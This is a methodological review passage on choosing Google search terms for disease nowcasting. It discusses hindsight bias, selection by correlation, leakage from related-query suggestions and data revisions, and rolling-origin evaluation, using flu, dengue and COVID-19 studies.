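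The cross-validation is weaker evidence than it appears. Ocampo and colleagues took it as a sign that the good results for 2009 were no coincidence. But they had found the terms using cases from 2005 to 2008 and did not repeat the selection for each test year, so only the 2009 cases could provide an independent test.

From the table, the stepwise model's average for the other four years is (5 × 0.88 − 0.75)/4, or 0.91, well above its 0.75 for 2009. Selection bias would produce such a gap, but the other three models show almost none, and a single year is too little data to establish the cause.

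The year 2009 has only 12 monthly points, so the standard error of Fisher's z is 0.33. This gives a rough 95% interval of about 0.35 to 0.93 for the physician model's correlation of 0.77, and about 0.73 to 0.98 for the automatic model's 0.92. The true correlations could therefore be equal, or the automatic model could be much better. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat neighboring months as independent.

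Only the physician model, which used the doctors' terms, consistently showed the second, smaller peak that malaria has in Thailand each year. A model can miss this peak and still have a high correlation, because the main peak accounts for most of the variation. The physician model had the lowest overall correlation, but it might still have been more useful to a clinic preparing for the second peak. Ocampo and colleagues compared the peaks by looking at the graphs and gave no measure of how well the model matched the second one.

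The microscopy queries have a different problem, which is that the researchers explained them only after finding that they fit. Ocampo and colleagues suggest that laboratory technicians look up microscopy when they have more blood samples to examine. That is plausible, but it is also plausible that students look it up at the same point in every school year. The researchers acknowledge that someone would need to investigate who was searching. A doctor's reason for choosing a query beforehand is better evidence than a researcher's explanation of a query already known to fit.

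### How does hindsight get into a list?

People who choose terms after an outbreak know which words it made popular. They may put those words on the list without looking at any search data, and then test the list on the same outbreak.

Research on financial markets shows how this can happen. Preis and colleagues tested a rule for trading on the US stock market based on how often people searched for certain words. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2013), in *Predicting financial markets with Google Trends and not so random keywords*, pointed out that the words came from Financial Times editions published between August 2004 and June 2011. The test period began in 2004, so a trader at the time could not have compiled the list.

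For comparison, Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed collected the names of 200 ailments, 100 classic cars and 100 arcade games that they believed people knew before 2004. They applied a similar trading rule to these words and to the finance words, and calculated a t-statistic for each (the average profit divided by its standard error). A value above about 2 usually counts as statistically significant. The best finance words reached 2.0, but "bone cancer" reached 2.4 and the arcade game "Moon Patrol" reached 2.7. Among 100 words with no predictive value, the highest t-statistic would typically be about 2.5 by chance.

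In the original study, "debt" scored 2.3 and "color" 2.2. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed noted that the study and the press discussed "debt" but not "color", though the scores were statistically indistinguishable. In a later paper, *Do Google Trend data contain more predictability than price returns?* (2014), they averaged the rule's results over whole lists of words. With the finance words, the rule made a small profit that could easily have been luck. From 2011, when the newspaper editions ended, it made no profit with them.

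### Asking patients in South Korea

Patients might seem a better source of terms than doctors, since they do the searching. In *Correlation between National Influenza Surveillance Data and Google Trends in South Korea*, Cho, Sohn and colleagues (2013) asked 100 emergency-room patients what they had typed, if they had ever searched for influenza. The researchers chose 12 terms based on the answers, the definition of influenza-like illness and their own discussions. Clinicians added two of these terms, "bird flu" and the drug name "Tamiflu".

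The survey took place after the 2011–12 season, the last of the five studied. The table shows how five of the terms correlated with ILI. It leaves out 2007–08, when most terms had too little data.

| Season | H1N1 | New flu | Tamiflu | Bird flu | Fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | −0.09 | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.14 | −0.37 |
| 2009–10 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 2010–11 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
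| 2011–12 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| All five seasons | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

Over the whole period, no term had a correlation with ILI above 0.53. Single-season correlations reached 0.93 twice, but neither compared searches with ILI in the same week. In 2010–11, searches for "bird flu" had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of laboratory tests positive for influenza. This was the highest of 90 single-season correlations, and it used monthly data, so only about 12 points. Two seasons earlier, the same comparison had given −0.39. In 2011–12, searches for "Tamiflu" had a correlation of 0.93 with the following week's ILI.

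In 2008–09, the last season before the pandemic reached its height, none of the 12 terms had a correlation with ILI above 0.33. The Korean media began calling the pandemic virus "new flu", so a survey in 2008 would have been very unlikely to produce that term. Hindsight may explain the later improvement, but Cho and colleagues suggest that smartphones and the experience of the pandemic may also have changed how people search. They acknowledge that the timing of the survey probably favored recent terms, and conclude that the searches were not good enough for a predictive model.

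A sensible term can also work poorly in another place. "Fever" had been the best term in Guangdong, but in South Korea its correlation with ILI was 0.24.

### Symptoms that doctors and the public discover together

Few doctors would have listed loss of smell as a search term for COVID-19 in February 2020. By the time they knew to include it, newspapers were also reporting the symptom to the public. In *Tracking COVID-19 using taste and smell loss Google searches*, Asseo, Fierro and colleagues (2020) compared searches with new cases across Italian regions and American states. In the week of 11–17 March, searches for smell loss correlated with new cases at 0.97 across the Italian regions for which Google gave figures. In the first week of April, the correlation across American states was 0.74.

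The match between searches and cases in Italy was probably real at first, because searches had begun to rise before the first news reports on 16 March. Asseo and colleagues also checked searches for hearing loss and sight loss as controls, and these showed no such relation. But when they followed each country as a whole through August, the correlation with cases gradually fell in Italy and swung widely in the United States, including during the summer surge. They concluded that these searches were not reliable for monitoring the pandemic.

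Toomre, Kandula and Shaman (2023) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Longitudinal Association of COVID-19 Hospitalization and Death with Online Search*. They found that searches for loss of smell or taste were associated over several years with later hospitalizations and deaths. The two results can both be right, because official case counts miss a varying share of infections, so a search term may track hospitalizations better than cases.

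Someone who lists every known symptom also ends up with a large pool of terms. In *Need of care in interpreting Google Trends-based COVID-19 infodemiological study results*, Sato, Mano and colleagues (2021) chose 54 symptom terms in English and 60 in Japanese, using what they call an arbitrary definition. In a plain correlation test across nine countries, a median of 33 terms were significantly related to COVID-19. The median fell to 10 when they removed trends and seasonal patterns, checked whether past searches improved predictions of cases, and corrected for the number of terms tested. "Loss of smell" remained significant in all nine countries, but in Japan it lost significance once they also accounted for news coverage.

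### Pruning a list

Even a list written in good faith can turn into a selection by correlation if the researchers drop the terms that don't fit the disease data. For *Cumulative Query Method for Influenza Surveillance Using Search Engine Data* (2014), Seo, Jo and colleagues surveyed 200 residents of Seoul in September 2012. Only 56 had searched for influenza, and 23 of them answered "new flu". The answers and the definition of ILI gave 14 words for influenza and 14 related words, such as "vaccine" and "symptom". Seo and colleagues used each influenza word alone and with each related word, which produced 210 candidate queries.

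Candidate queries passed if their correlation with influenza-like illness was at least 0.7 in one season, and were then checked in later seasons. Of the 13 that passed in 2009–10, only 4 reached 0.7 the next season and 2 the season after. Of the 15 that passed in 2010–11, 6 passed again in 2011–12. The correlation for the combination of "flu" and "vaccine" fell from 0.87 in the pandemic season to −0.06, probably because people had been looking for a new vaccine while cases were high. Selection bias and the unusual pandemic season probably both contributed to these drops, but their effects can't be separated using these figures.

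Adding the surviving terms together made the estimates steadier, but not permanently. Sums of terms chosen in 2010–11 all had correlations of at least 0.78 the next season. The sum of the ten best terms from 2009–10 had a correlation of 0.94 the next season but only 0.49 the season after.

Aiken and colleagues also pruned their common-sense terms. For the cholera outbreak in Yemen, they tried "diarrhea" and the Arabic words for cholera and diarrhea, but dropped these terms because none improved on the English word "cholera". They reported dropping them, so readers can take the selection into account. Otherwise, "cholera" would look like the only term they had considered.

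Other researchers let a program propose terms and then remove those that look irrelevant. Chan, Sahai and colleagues (2011), in *Using Web Search Query Data to Monitor Dengue Epidemics*, did this for five countries. They ranked Google queries by correlation with past dengue cases, discarded those that were "obviously unrelated", and added the rest one at a time until the fit stopped improving. They held out one complete season in each country to test the final model. The correlations in those seasons were 0.83 for Bolivia, 0.99 for Brazil and 0.94 for India, Indonesia and Singapore.

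These are fair tests of the chosen queries, though each covers only one season. For Singapore, Chan and colleagues went back to 2007 because there had been no significant outbreak since. The 0.94 therefore measures how well the model follows a large outbreak, which is easier to detect than a small one. It is little evidence of whether the model would have given false alarms in quiet years.

*Using internet search queries for infectious disease surveillance* (2014) combined the two approaches. The researchers listed disease names and colloquial terms, then sorted up to 300 Google Correlate matches per disease by hand and added the related queries. Sorting by hand removes irrelevant queries but does not correct the inflated scores of those that remain.

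Hand-sorting also depends on who does it. *Forecasting infectious disease prevalence with associated uncertainty using neural networks* (2024) criticizes Google Flu Trends for introducing bias by ignoring queries based on its developers' opinions. The published method for Google Flu Trends had no such step, but the objection applies to the dengue models. Two people could disagree about whether a query on mosquito nets is related to dengue, and someone who has seen the test season may be tempted to keep the queries that fit it.

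### Writing the list down in advance

Published guidance doesn't call for all the information readers need to judge a list of search terms. *Google Trends for health research* (2023) advises researchers to report the exact keywords and how they combined them, but says only that the reason for choosing each one "can also be added". Its advice on keywords doesn't mention reporting rejected terms or when the keywords were chosen.

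Unless the rejected terms are reported, readers can't tell how many terms were tried. If a team tries five lists of ten meaningless terms and publishes only the best match, it has tried 50 terms. With the equivalent of 12 independent observations, the highest correlation expected by chance rises from 0.47 for 10 terms to 0.64 for 50. The same happens if five teams try one list each and only the successful team publishes.

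A defensible expert list therefore needs four things:

1. The experts write down every term and the reason for it before they see the test data, and deposit the list somewhere public that records the date.
2. The list gives the exact wording of each search. Google Trends treats plurals, misspellings and accented letters as different searches, so a single idea can supply several series to choose from.
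3. The researchers state in advance how they will drop terms, and apply that rule only to the selection period.
4. The final report includes every rejected term and every list that failed, with their scores.

Experts who choose terms for a study of past seasons already know what happened in those seasons. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed addressed this problem by using only sources that existed at the time. A flu researcher could similarly take terms from patient leaflets and medical websites archived before the test period. This is less convincing than a list deposited in advance, because the researcher still chooses which leaflets to use, but it would at least keep the term "new flu" out of a test that starts in 2008.

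Researchers can do another easy check by putting an equally long control list of unrelated words through the same steps, including any pruning. If the control list scores nearly as well as the experts' list, the experts' score mostly reflects luck or a seasonal pattern that the searches share with the disease.

A list fixed in advance can't include words that don't exist yet. A Korean list from 2008 would have missed "new flu", the most common search for flu a year later. Researchers can add such words as they appear, if they record the date of each addition and use the word only from that date. "New flu" could then help to estimate flu in the winter of 2009 without improving the model's score for the previous spring.

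## What do automatic related-search suggestions add, and what information do they leak?

Google Trends suggests related queries for a seed term, and these can add wordings to an expert's list that no doctor would think of. Google doesn't compare the suggestions with case counts, so they are less prone to chance matches than queries picked because they followed a disease curve. But the suggestions reflect what people searched for during the dates requested. If those dates include the winter used for testing, searches from that winter helped to choose the terms.

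### How Google generates the list

Google's help page *Find related searches* describes two lists. "Top" contains the terms that people most often searched for in the same session as the seed term. "Rising" contains the terms whose search volume grew most since the previous period, and it shows "Breakout" instead of a percentage when growth exceeds 5,000%. A term that went from 20 searches to 1,100 would get that label, so a rare term can reach the rising list on very few searches. According to a Google News Initiative lesson for journalists, Google measures growth from 2004 when a request covers the full history since that year.

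Both lists change with the place, dates and category requested. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, used the top list for "flu" within Google's "Cold and Flu" category. They requested the whole period from 2004 onward to exclude terms tied to a single event, such as "flu 2024". They repeated the request for each American state and added 161 terms from earlier research, which gave them about 500 terms per state.

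A long period reduces the influence of any one season but doesn't remove it. The rising list is riskier, because a request covering an outbreak returns the terms that the outbreak made popular, such as "new flu" in South Korea in 2009.

Hölzl and colleagues reviewed 360 social-science studies and found that 36 used related searches to justify their choice of keywords. The review excluded studies of the spread of disease, so the share in that field may differ.

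### Suggestions compared with curve matching

Memon, Razak and Weber (2020), in *Lifestyle Disease Surveillance Using Population Search Behavior*, collected search terms for diabetes and obesity from both Google Correlate and related queries. They gave Google Correlate the rates of each condition in each American state, and its matches for diabetes included "sell avon" and "medicine for dogs". The related queries included "diabetes symptoms" and "signs of diabetes".

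The related queries also included "icd 10", a system of diagnosis codes that medical staff are more likely to look up than patients. For obesity, they included "pizza delivery" and the job site "indeed.com". Memon and colleagues had used terms from their other methods as extra seeds, which may explain some of the odd results. Searches in the same session can also have different purposes, such as looking up a symptom and then ordering dinner. The researchers removed irrelevant terms, brand names and rarely searched terms by hand.

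Researchers who stayed with Google Correlate had much more to remove. Rohart, Milinovich and colleagues (2016), in *Disease surveillance based on Internet-based linear models*, studied 24 diseases in Australia. For each one they could get up to 1,800 terms, because they requested 100 matches for the country and for each of its eight states and territories, over two periods. The table shows what happened to five of the lists:

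| Disease | Terms returned | Without duplicates | Judged relevant | Final list | With usable data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 1,799 | 701 | 16 | 20 | 8 |
| Whooping cough | 1,629 | 1,287 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Ross River virus | 1,316 | 931 | 19 | 19 | 6 |
| Murray Valley encephalitis | 913 | 538 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Pneumococcal disease | 777 | 304 | 54 | 69 | 34 |

The final lists include terms from the team's earlier research, so some are longer than the list of relevant terms. For influenza, only about 2% of the distinct terms had any connection with the disease.

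Even after the other 98% had been removed by hand, the list of terms still depended on data from the test years. Rohart and colleagues tested their models on 2012 and 2013, but both of the periods they gave to Google Correlate ran to 2013. For half of the models, they chose terms afresh every week using only past data, but they chose from this same list, so a relevant term that stopped following the disease in 2012 was less likely to be on it.

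Even with that advantage, some terms predicted badly. "Discharge" had a rank correlation of 0.79 with gonorrhea cases across 2009–13, the highest for any of the 24 diseases. But the best gonorrhea model had a mean squared error of 1.18 when predicting one week ahead in 2012–13, compared with 0.28 for pneumococcal disease.

The team's earlier paper, *Using internet search queries for infectious disease surveillance*, screened 64 diseases using 164 search terms and found a significant correlation for 17 of the diseases, including gonorrhea and chlamydia. For those two, both cases and searches had been rising for years, and the positive correlation disappeared when the researchers compared each month with the same month a year earlier. A related query can match a disease in the same misleading way, since Google doesn't check why the query's volume is rising.

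### Dengue in five countries

In *Advances in using Internet searches to track dengue*, Yang, Kou and colleagues (2017) also planned to use Google Correlate, but many of the terms it returned were unrelated to dengue. They switched to Google Trends and took the top ten related queries for "dengue" in each country, ignoring any unrelated to dengue. Native speakers later checked the lists.

Their model estimated each month's cases from the ten search terms and from case counts for the previous 12 months and the month two years earlier. They refitted it every month on the latest two years of data. Because they had 23 possible inputs and only 24 months of data, they used lasso to discard most of the inputs.

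The table shows each RMSE divided by the persistence baseline's RMSE, so a value below 1 is better than the baseline. Google Dengue Trends was a public service similar to Google Flu Trends.

| Country | Suggested terms only | Google Dengue Trends | Past cases only | Past cases and suggested terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Mexico | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
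| Thailand | 1.36 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Singapore | 1.29 | 1.18 | 1.15 | 0.89 |
| Taiwan | 12.21 | Not published | 1.85 | 2.18 |

The combined model did best in every country except Taiwan, and its correlation with official counts ranged from 0.90 in Singapore to 0.97 in Brazil. The suggested terms may not explain all of its advantage, because the model with only past cases used five earlier months and no penalty, while the combined model could choose from 13 earlier months. Yang and colleagues would have needed to run the combined model without its search terms to isolate what the suggestions added.

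On their own, the suggested terms had a larger RMSE than Google Dengue Trends in all four countries where both were available, although they had a smaller mean absolute error in Mexico and Singapore. The comparison is unfair to the suggested terms. Google launched its dengue service in 2011, and the tests for Brazil and Mexico began in 2006, so Google could choose queries that had matched dengue data from several of the test years.

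The suggested terms may also reflect hindsight. Yang and colleagues downloaded Brazil's case counts in July 2015, more than two years after the Brazilian test period ended, and probably collected the suggestions around then or later. Lasso selected among the ten terms using only data from past months, but the list of ten may have reflected searches from the whole period.

In Taiwan, the model with only search terms had an RMSE of almost 30,000 cases a month, compared with about 2,400 for repeating the previous month's count. Taiwan had very little dengue until large outbreaks in 2014 and 2015, so there was almost nothing from which to learn how searches related to cases before public interest surged.

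### Dutch influenza and the word "griep"

In *Using web search queries to monitor influenza-like illness*, Schneider, van Gool and colleagues (2020) simulated a season of nowcasts for the Netherlands. To choose terms without relying on their own judgment, they entered "griep", the Dutch word for flu, and took the 25 most related queries. Six of these contained a year: "griep 2014" through "griep 2018", and "symptomen griep 2018". The researchers dropped these six because they expected such terms to predict poorly in other years.

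That left 20 terms, including the seed. Schneider and colleagues added the square of each term, to allow for curved relationships, and the product of every pair, to allow for combinations. This gave 20 + 20 + 190 = 230 variables.

They tested the method on the 52 weeks from August 2017 to early August 2018, assuming that official figures arrived four weeks late. Each week they:

1. Hid the last four weeks of official figures and kept everything earlier, back to August 2013.
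2. Used lasso to choose variables and fit a model to the remaining weeks. To set the penalty, they simulated earlier nowcasts within those weeks and picked the value whose worst error was smallest.
3. Estimated the four hidden weeks from the search data, then moved forward a week and started again.

For the current week, the 52 models had a mean absolute error of 1.40 cases per 10,000 people, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.09 to 1.75. The correlation with the official figures was about 0.94. The average error includes many quiet weeks. The largest error was 6.36, at the peak in March 2018, when the official rate was 16.97. The models put the start of the epidemic one week too early and the peak three weeks too early.

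Each model kept only three to five of the 230 variables. "Griep" had by far the most weight in every model, and the other coefficients were not significantly different from zero. One likely reason is that the series for "griep" already included "griep koorts" (flu fever), "griep kind" (flu child) and most of the other suggestions. According to Djorno and colleagues, Google's figures for a search term include longer searches that contain it. The only suggestions Schneider and colleagues kept that did not contain "griep" were "symptomen" (symptoms), "koorts" (fever), "verkoudheid" (common cold) and "ziek" (ill), all of which a Dutch doctor could have supplied.

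### How much did the Dutch suggestions leak?

Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that information may have leaked from later weeks to earlier ones, because they retrieved all the search data after the season. Hardly anyone would have typed the two terms containing "2018" before the test season, so searches from that season must have influenced the list of suggestions. If the published table keeps Google's order, "griep 2018" was the fourth suggestion, ahead of any term naming another year.

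Dropping those two terms removed the visible evidence of hindsight, but hindsight may still have influenced which other terms were on the list. For example, "griep heerst" (flu going around) contains no date, but it may have been included because many people searched for it in early 2018.

The leak through the list was probably small, since anyone would have chosen "griep" without Google's help. Two further runs of the 52 models would give a better answer:

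- **The seed alone.** With only "griep" and its square as inputs, the error would show how much the suggestions contributed in total. If it stayed near 1.40, the list can't have leaked much of value.
- **A list from before the season.** With suggestions retrieved in July 2017 and everything else unchanged, any increase in the error would measure the leak through the list.

Suppose the error was 1.60 with the seed alone and 1.50 with the earlier list. The suggestions would then have given a real improvement of 0.10, and hindsight would account for the remaining 0.10. Differences this small could easily be luck in a single season, so the comparison would need several seasons.

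An analyst can approximate the related queries that Google Trends would have given in July 2017 by requesting them today for August 2013 to July 2017. The match should be close, though Google may since have changed how it collects or processes the data.

We can't tell from the published errors whether a leak favored the test season. The average error for the current week was 1.40 in the test season, lower than the 1.68 in the simulated nowcasts that Schneider and colleagues used to set the penalty. A leak could explain the difference, but so could the amount of data, because some of the earlier models were trained on only a year of data.

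### How the search figures themselves can leak

Even fixing the list of queries years in advance doesn't guarantee a fair test, because Google can return different figures for the same past week depending on when and how the analyst requests them.

Each request is scaled so that its highest value is 100, which means a later, higher peak lowers all the earlier values. If an analyst downloads a whole winter in summer and finds a value of 40 for December, searches must have reached 2.5 times the December level at some point in the period. Someone working in December could not have known that. Rohart and colleagues tested predictions for 2012 and 2013 using data that ran to July 2014, so a peak after the test could have changed the scale.

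Rescaling does little harm in a linear model fitted and tested on one download. If every value of a term halves, its coefficient doubles and the estimate stays the same. Schneider and colleagues also standardized their inputs, which removes the scale. But a rule such as "raise the alarm when the index passes 50" can benefit from hindsight, because the index value depends on the later peak. In real use, an analyst who fits a model to one download and applies it to the next can get badly wrong estimates.

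Rounding can also destroy information. Suppose a term's share of searches is 4 per million one week and 6 the next, and its previous maximum was 10. The index values are 40 and 60. If an outbreak later raises the share to 1,000 per million, those values become 0.4 and 0.6, a difference that whole numbers can't represent. Yang and colleagues suspect that a sudden burst of interest in dengue distorted the scale of Taiwan's search data.

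Djorno and colleagues explain that Google stores the result of each request for 24 hours and draws a new sample of searches after midnight UTC, so the same request can give different figures the next day. The random error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of sampled searches, which is about 1% for a term with 10,000 searches in the sample and about 20% for a term with 25. Hölzl and colleagues found reports that, for rare terms, samples of the same term drawn on different days moved in opposite directions. Only 26 of the 360 studies they reviewed used more than one sample.

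Averaging several downloads reduces the error, but it can make a test unrealistic. A researcher studying a past season can collect a new sample every day for two weeks, while someone who needs this week's nowcast on Monday has only one. The test should use a single download, or as many as the analyst could have collected by the date of each estimate.

Yang and colleagues checked whether resampling affected their results by downloading the data ten times within a week. Their combined model still beat the others in Brazil, Mexico, Thailand and Singapore. But all ten downloads came after the test periods, so the check doesn't show how the model would have performed with the figures available at the time.

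Changes to Google's system can cause larger differences than sampling. Google Trends marks improvements to its data collection or location data in 2011, 2016 and 2022. Djorno and colleagues noticed another apparent change in early 2024, when they repeatedly downloaded data for the same 161 terms in 52 locations. Zeros made up 64% of the values on 11 February, 84% two weeks later and 87% by 21 April. A realistic test therefore needs the dataset as it stood on the date of each estimate.

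Data for rare search terms have gaps, which Google shows as zeros. Rohart and colleagues began with 197 distinct terms but could get weekly national figures for only 106.

Analysts often drop search terms with many zeros in their data. This filter doesn't use the disease figures, so it causes no trouble in ordinary cross-validation. But in a simulation of real-time use, counting zeros from the test season is a form of look-ahead. An outbreak can make a rare term common, and a term that passed the filter only for that reason would not have been on the list beforehand.

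### A repair for noisy suggestions

Djorno and colleagues propose cleaning the search data in three steps:

1. **Combine rare terms.** They keep terms with fewer than 30% zeros, discard those with more than 99%, and group the rest by the similarity of their curves. They then request each group as a single search, joining the terms with "+", which Google treats as "or".
2. **Smooth the series.** They fit a smooth curve to a window of recent weeks, keep its value for the last week, and move the window forward. An ordinary centered average would use the following week too, which a forecaster wouldn't have.
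3. **Remove long-term trends.** They estimate each trend from the training period only and subtract it, or use week-to-week changes if the trend has no regular shape.

Combining search terms in one request works better than adding up separate downloads because Google counts the searches together before deciding whether there are too few to show. In Tennessee, the separate downloads for "cold virus", "high fever" and "symptoms of pneumonia" had 96%, 63% and 86% zeros. Adding them up left 60% zeros, while the combined request had 40%.

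Across all locations, Djorno and colleagues had 28,580 series from the suggestions, but only 814 were complete enough to use as they were. They combined another 8,841 into 341 groups and discarded the rest, about two-thirds of the total.

They tested the repaired data by predicting flu hospitalizations one week ahead from October 2022 to April 2024. The table shows the mean squared error as a multiple of the error of the same model without search data:

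| Search data added | National | States |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 1.54 | 1.22 |
| Combined | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Combined and smoothed | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Combined, smoothed and detrended | 0.42 | 0.76 |

The predictions were worse with unrepaired search data than with no search data. The fully repaired data reduced the error by 58% nationally and 24% across the states. The state results are more convincing, with improvements in 88% of states. Nationally, there were only 80 weekly errors to compare, and one statistical test found a significant difference (p = 0.044) while another did not (p = 0.37).

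The contrast between repaired and unrepaired data partly reflects how the series were selected. For each state, Djorno and colleagues kept the quarter of the repaired series that correlated best with hospitalizations, but only the top 2% of the unrepaired ones, up to 35 in each case. The stricter cut-off applied to a much larger pool of noisy series, so more of them could correlate well by chance.

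They calculated those correlations on the training period alone, which avoids one source of bias. But they requested suggestions for the full history from 2004 onward, which appears to include the test winters. Smoothing can't restore the list that Google would have given in October 2022. Hindsight in the list was not enough to produce a good score, though, since the unrepaired data came from the same suggestions and did not score well.

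### What Google offers in 2026

Google now also suggests search terms using its AI model, Gemini. In January 2026, *An easier way to explore Search trends with Gemini* (Kalush, 2026) announced a new version of the Google Trends Explore page, in which Gemini proposes up to eight search terms for a subject and plots them directly on the graph. The new version also shows twice as many rising queries. In September, *Google Trends Explore Page Adds Filter By Category* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that users could filter the results by category, with or without a search term.

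These tools speed up building a candidate pool, but they can also introduce hindsight. An AI model may have learned from articles about past outbreaks which symptoms and drug names became important. If an analyst asks it in 2026 for terms to test on the winter of 2020, "loss of smell" is an obvious suggestion. Restricting the dates on the graph wouldn't remove that knowledge from the model.

The Google Trends API, a new data service open to selected testers, avoids the rescaling problem. Testers can save each week's figures and add the next week's without changing the old ones. Search Engine Journal reported that the data run to two days before the request, which is recent enough for a weekly nowcast.

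A common scale doesn't prevent look-ahead if the analyst chooses the terms after the season. Google describes the service as providing figures by date and region but doesn't mention related queries, so analysts may still have to save those from the website.

*GoogleTrendArchive* (Urman, Hannák and Baumann, 2026) shows that saving Google's suggestions is practical. The researchers archived Trending Now, a separate Google page that lists searches as they surge and needs no seed term. Google keeps only the last seven days of lists, so they ran a program every morning to save them for 125 countries. Between November 2024 and January 2026 they recorded 7.6 million surges, with gaps totaling about 14 days.

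The archive may have limited use for flu, because half of the surges lasted 3.3 hours or less and none lasted more than two days, while flu searches build up over weeks. But archiving would also work for related queries. Before each season, an analyst could save the list for "flu" along with the date of the request and the place, period and category selected. A test on that season could then use the suggestions as they stood before it began.

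## How can a choice of queries be tested on later periods?

The best substitute for testing a nowcast live is to replay the past one week at a time, which is called rolling-origin evaluation. The analyst goes back to a date, builds the model using only the data available then, estimates that week's disease level, then moves forward a week and repeats the process. The replay has to include the choice of search terms, because a live system would also have had to choose them without seeing later weeks.

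### Replaying five seasons

At each date, the analyst:

1. Builds the candidate pool from sources that existed by then, such as a saved list of related queries.
2. Drops terms that hardly anyone had searched for up to that date.
3. Chooses terms using only the disease figures published so far.
4. Sets the number of terms, the penalty and any lag by rehearsing on earlier seasons.
5. Fits the model to the disease figures published so far.
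6. Estimates the current week, saves the estimate and moves to the next date.

At the end, the analyst compares the saved estimates with the settled official figures.

Suppose there are five flu seasons, each running from August to July. Repeating steps 1 to 4 every week would be laborious, so the analyst can repeat them only each August, if the live system would do the same. The analyst still carries out steps 5 and 6 every week.

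| Date of selection | Seasons used to choose terms | Rehearsals to set the number of terms | Season predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| August before season 3 | 1–2 | Choose on 1, test on 2 | 3 |
| August before season 4 | 1–3 | The same, then choose on 1–2, test on 3 | 4 |
| August before season 5 | 1–4 | The same, then choose on 1–3, test on 4 | 5 |

Official figures run two weeks late, so in week 20 of season 4 the analyst has search data through week 20 but disease figures only through week 18. The model for that week therefore uses seasons 1 to 3 and the first 18 weeks of season 4. The replay produces about 156 estimates over the three predicted seasons.

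Studies commonly carry out some of these steps only once, on the whole record:

| Step | Shortcut | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Build the pool | Collect suggestions after the test season | Schneider and colleagues, Dutch flu |
| Drop rare terms | Count zeros in all seasons, including the test seasons | Priedhorsky and colleagues, US flu |
| Choose terms | Match queries to disease figures that include the test years | Rohart and colleagues, Australian diseases |
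| Set the number of terms | Keep the number that did best in the test period | Hansen and colleagues, US flu (apparently) |
| Obtain disease figures | Download the final, revised series | Priedhorsky and colleagues, US flu |

The table omits fitting because researchers repeat that step most often. A paper can therefore truthfully describe a model as retrained every week on past data, even if the researchers chose the search terms with hindsight.

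### Why hold out whole seasons?

If the training data include part of a winter, the model can fit that winter's ratio of searches to cases, which may be very different the next year. A test on weeks scattered through all five seasons would probably have hidden much of the overestimate that Priedhorsky and colleagues found with queries about contagion.

Weekly refitting also fits the model to data from the current winter. This is legitimate, since a live system could do it too, but it can hide a poor choice of terms because each new official figure helps to correct the coefficients. Priedhorsky and colleagues left their models unchanged for two whole seasons to make the test harder. An analyst can run both versions, using the refitted one to estimate how well the system would work in use and the unchanged one as a stricter test of the terms.

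A single season is weak evidence, however many weeks it contains. A new list of terms that is no better than the old one has an even chance of beating it in one season, but only a 1 in 32 chance of beating it in all of five independent seasons. The score also depends heavily on which season the analyst tests. Google Flu Trends did very well on its 42 held-out weeks but missed the 2009 pandemic shortly afterwards.

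Using many overlapping test windows doesn't solve this problem. Velichko and Mahmoud (2026), in *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series*, tested whether searches for "loss of smell" improved predictions of American COVID-19 cases. They used 828 windows of 400 days, training on the earlier part of each and testing on the rest. Adding the searches reduced the error by about 10% on average. But neighboring windows shared 399 days, and the 1,227-day record has room for only three separate windows, so Velichko and Mahmoud warn against counting the windows as independent tests. They fixed their search terms before the final analysis, but took them from their own exploratory work on Google searches and COVID-19, so the choice was not blind.

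The test period should include at least one unusual season. A query about spring training could pass tests on many ordinary winters and would fail only when flu arrived at an unusual time of year. A very severe winter, or a mild one with heavy news coverage, would test for other weaknesses. The analyst should report the error for the unusual season separately, because an average over several years can hide it.

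If the record contains no unusual season, the analyst can create a disturbance, as Priedhorsky and colleagues did in their artificial series. With real searches, the analyst could double one term's volume for four weeks of the test season and measure how much the estimate changes. This shows how much a news story about that term could distort the estimate, but not how likely such a story is.

### Case counts as they stood at the time

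Health agencies revise their figures, so a realistic replay must use the data as they stood on each date. *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* explains that case counts typically only rise as late reports arrive. Percentages can be revised up or down, because reports for the numerator and the denominator may arrive at different speeds. CDC's ILI figure is a percentage, so an analyst can't assume that the first release is too low.

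Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, showed how much difference revisions can make. They re-examined a *Nature* paper in which Aygün and colleagues used an AI system to write programs that forecast COVID-19 hospitalizations in American states. For the 2024–25 season, the programs' average error was 11% lower than that of CDC's ensemble, which combines the forecasts of many teams. But those teams had worked in real time with provisional counts, while Aygün and colleagues made their forecasts afterwards with final counts.

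Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the last count available at the time later changed. A relative error below 1 means that the AI system's forecasts were better than the ensemble:

| Later change in the last available count | Relative error |
|---|---|
| 0–1% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

Where the counts had hardly changed, the AI system had no advantage. Of 1,430 combinations of state and week, the nine with the largest revisions accounted for 20% of its total advantage. Bracher and Funk conclude that virtually all of the advantage came from the revised data. The relative errors don't fall steadily from row to row, but it is hard to think of another reason why the advantage would disappear just where the revisions did. The test was flawed, but the method itself may have been good. The following season, its developers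 entered a revised version in live forecasting, and it ranked first for all three diseases covered.

Final figures can also distort a comparison between models, because they help a model that relies on recent case counts more than one that relies on searches. This can make the searches look less useful than they would be in practice. Delays in receiving the data also shorten the warning an indicator gives. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* gives the example of an indicator that runs two weeks ahead of the disease but takes a week to reach the analyst, which leaves one week of warning.

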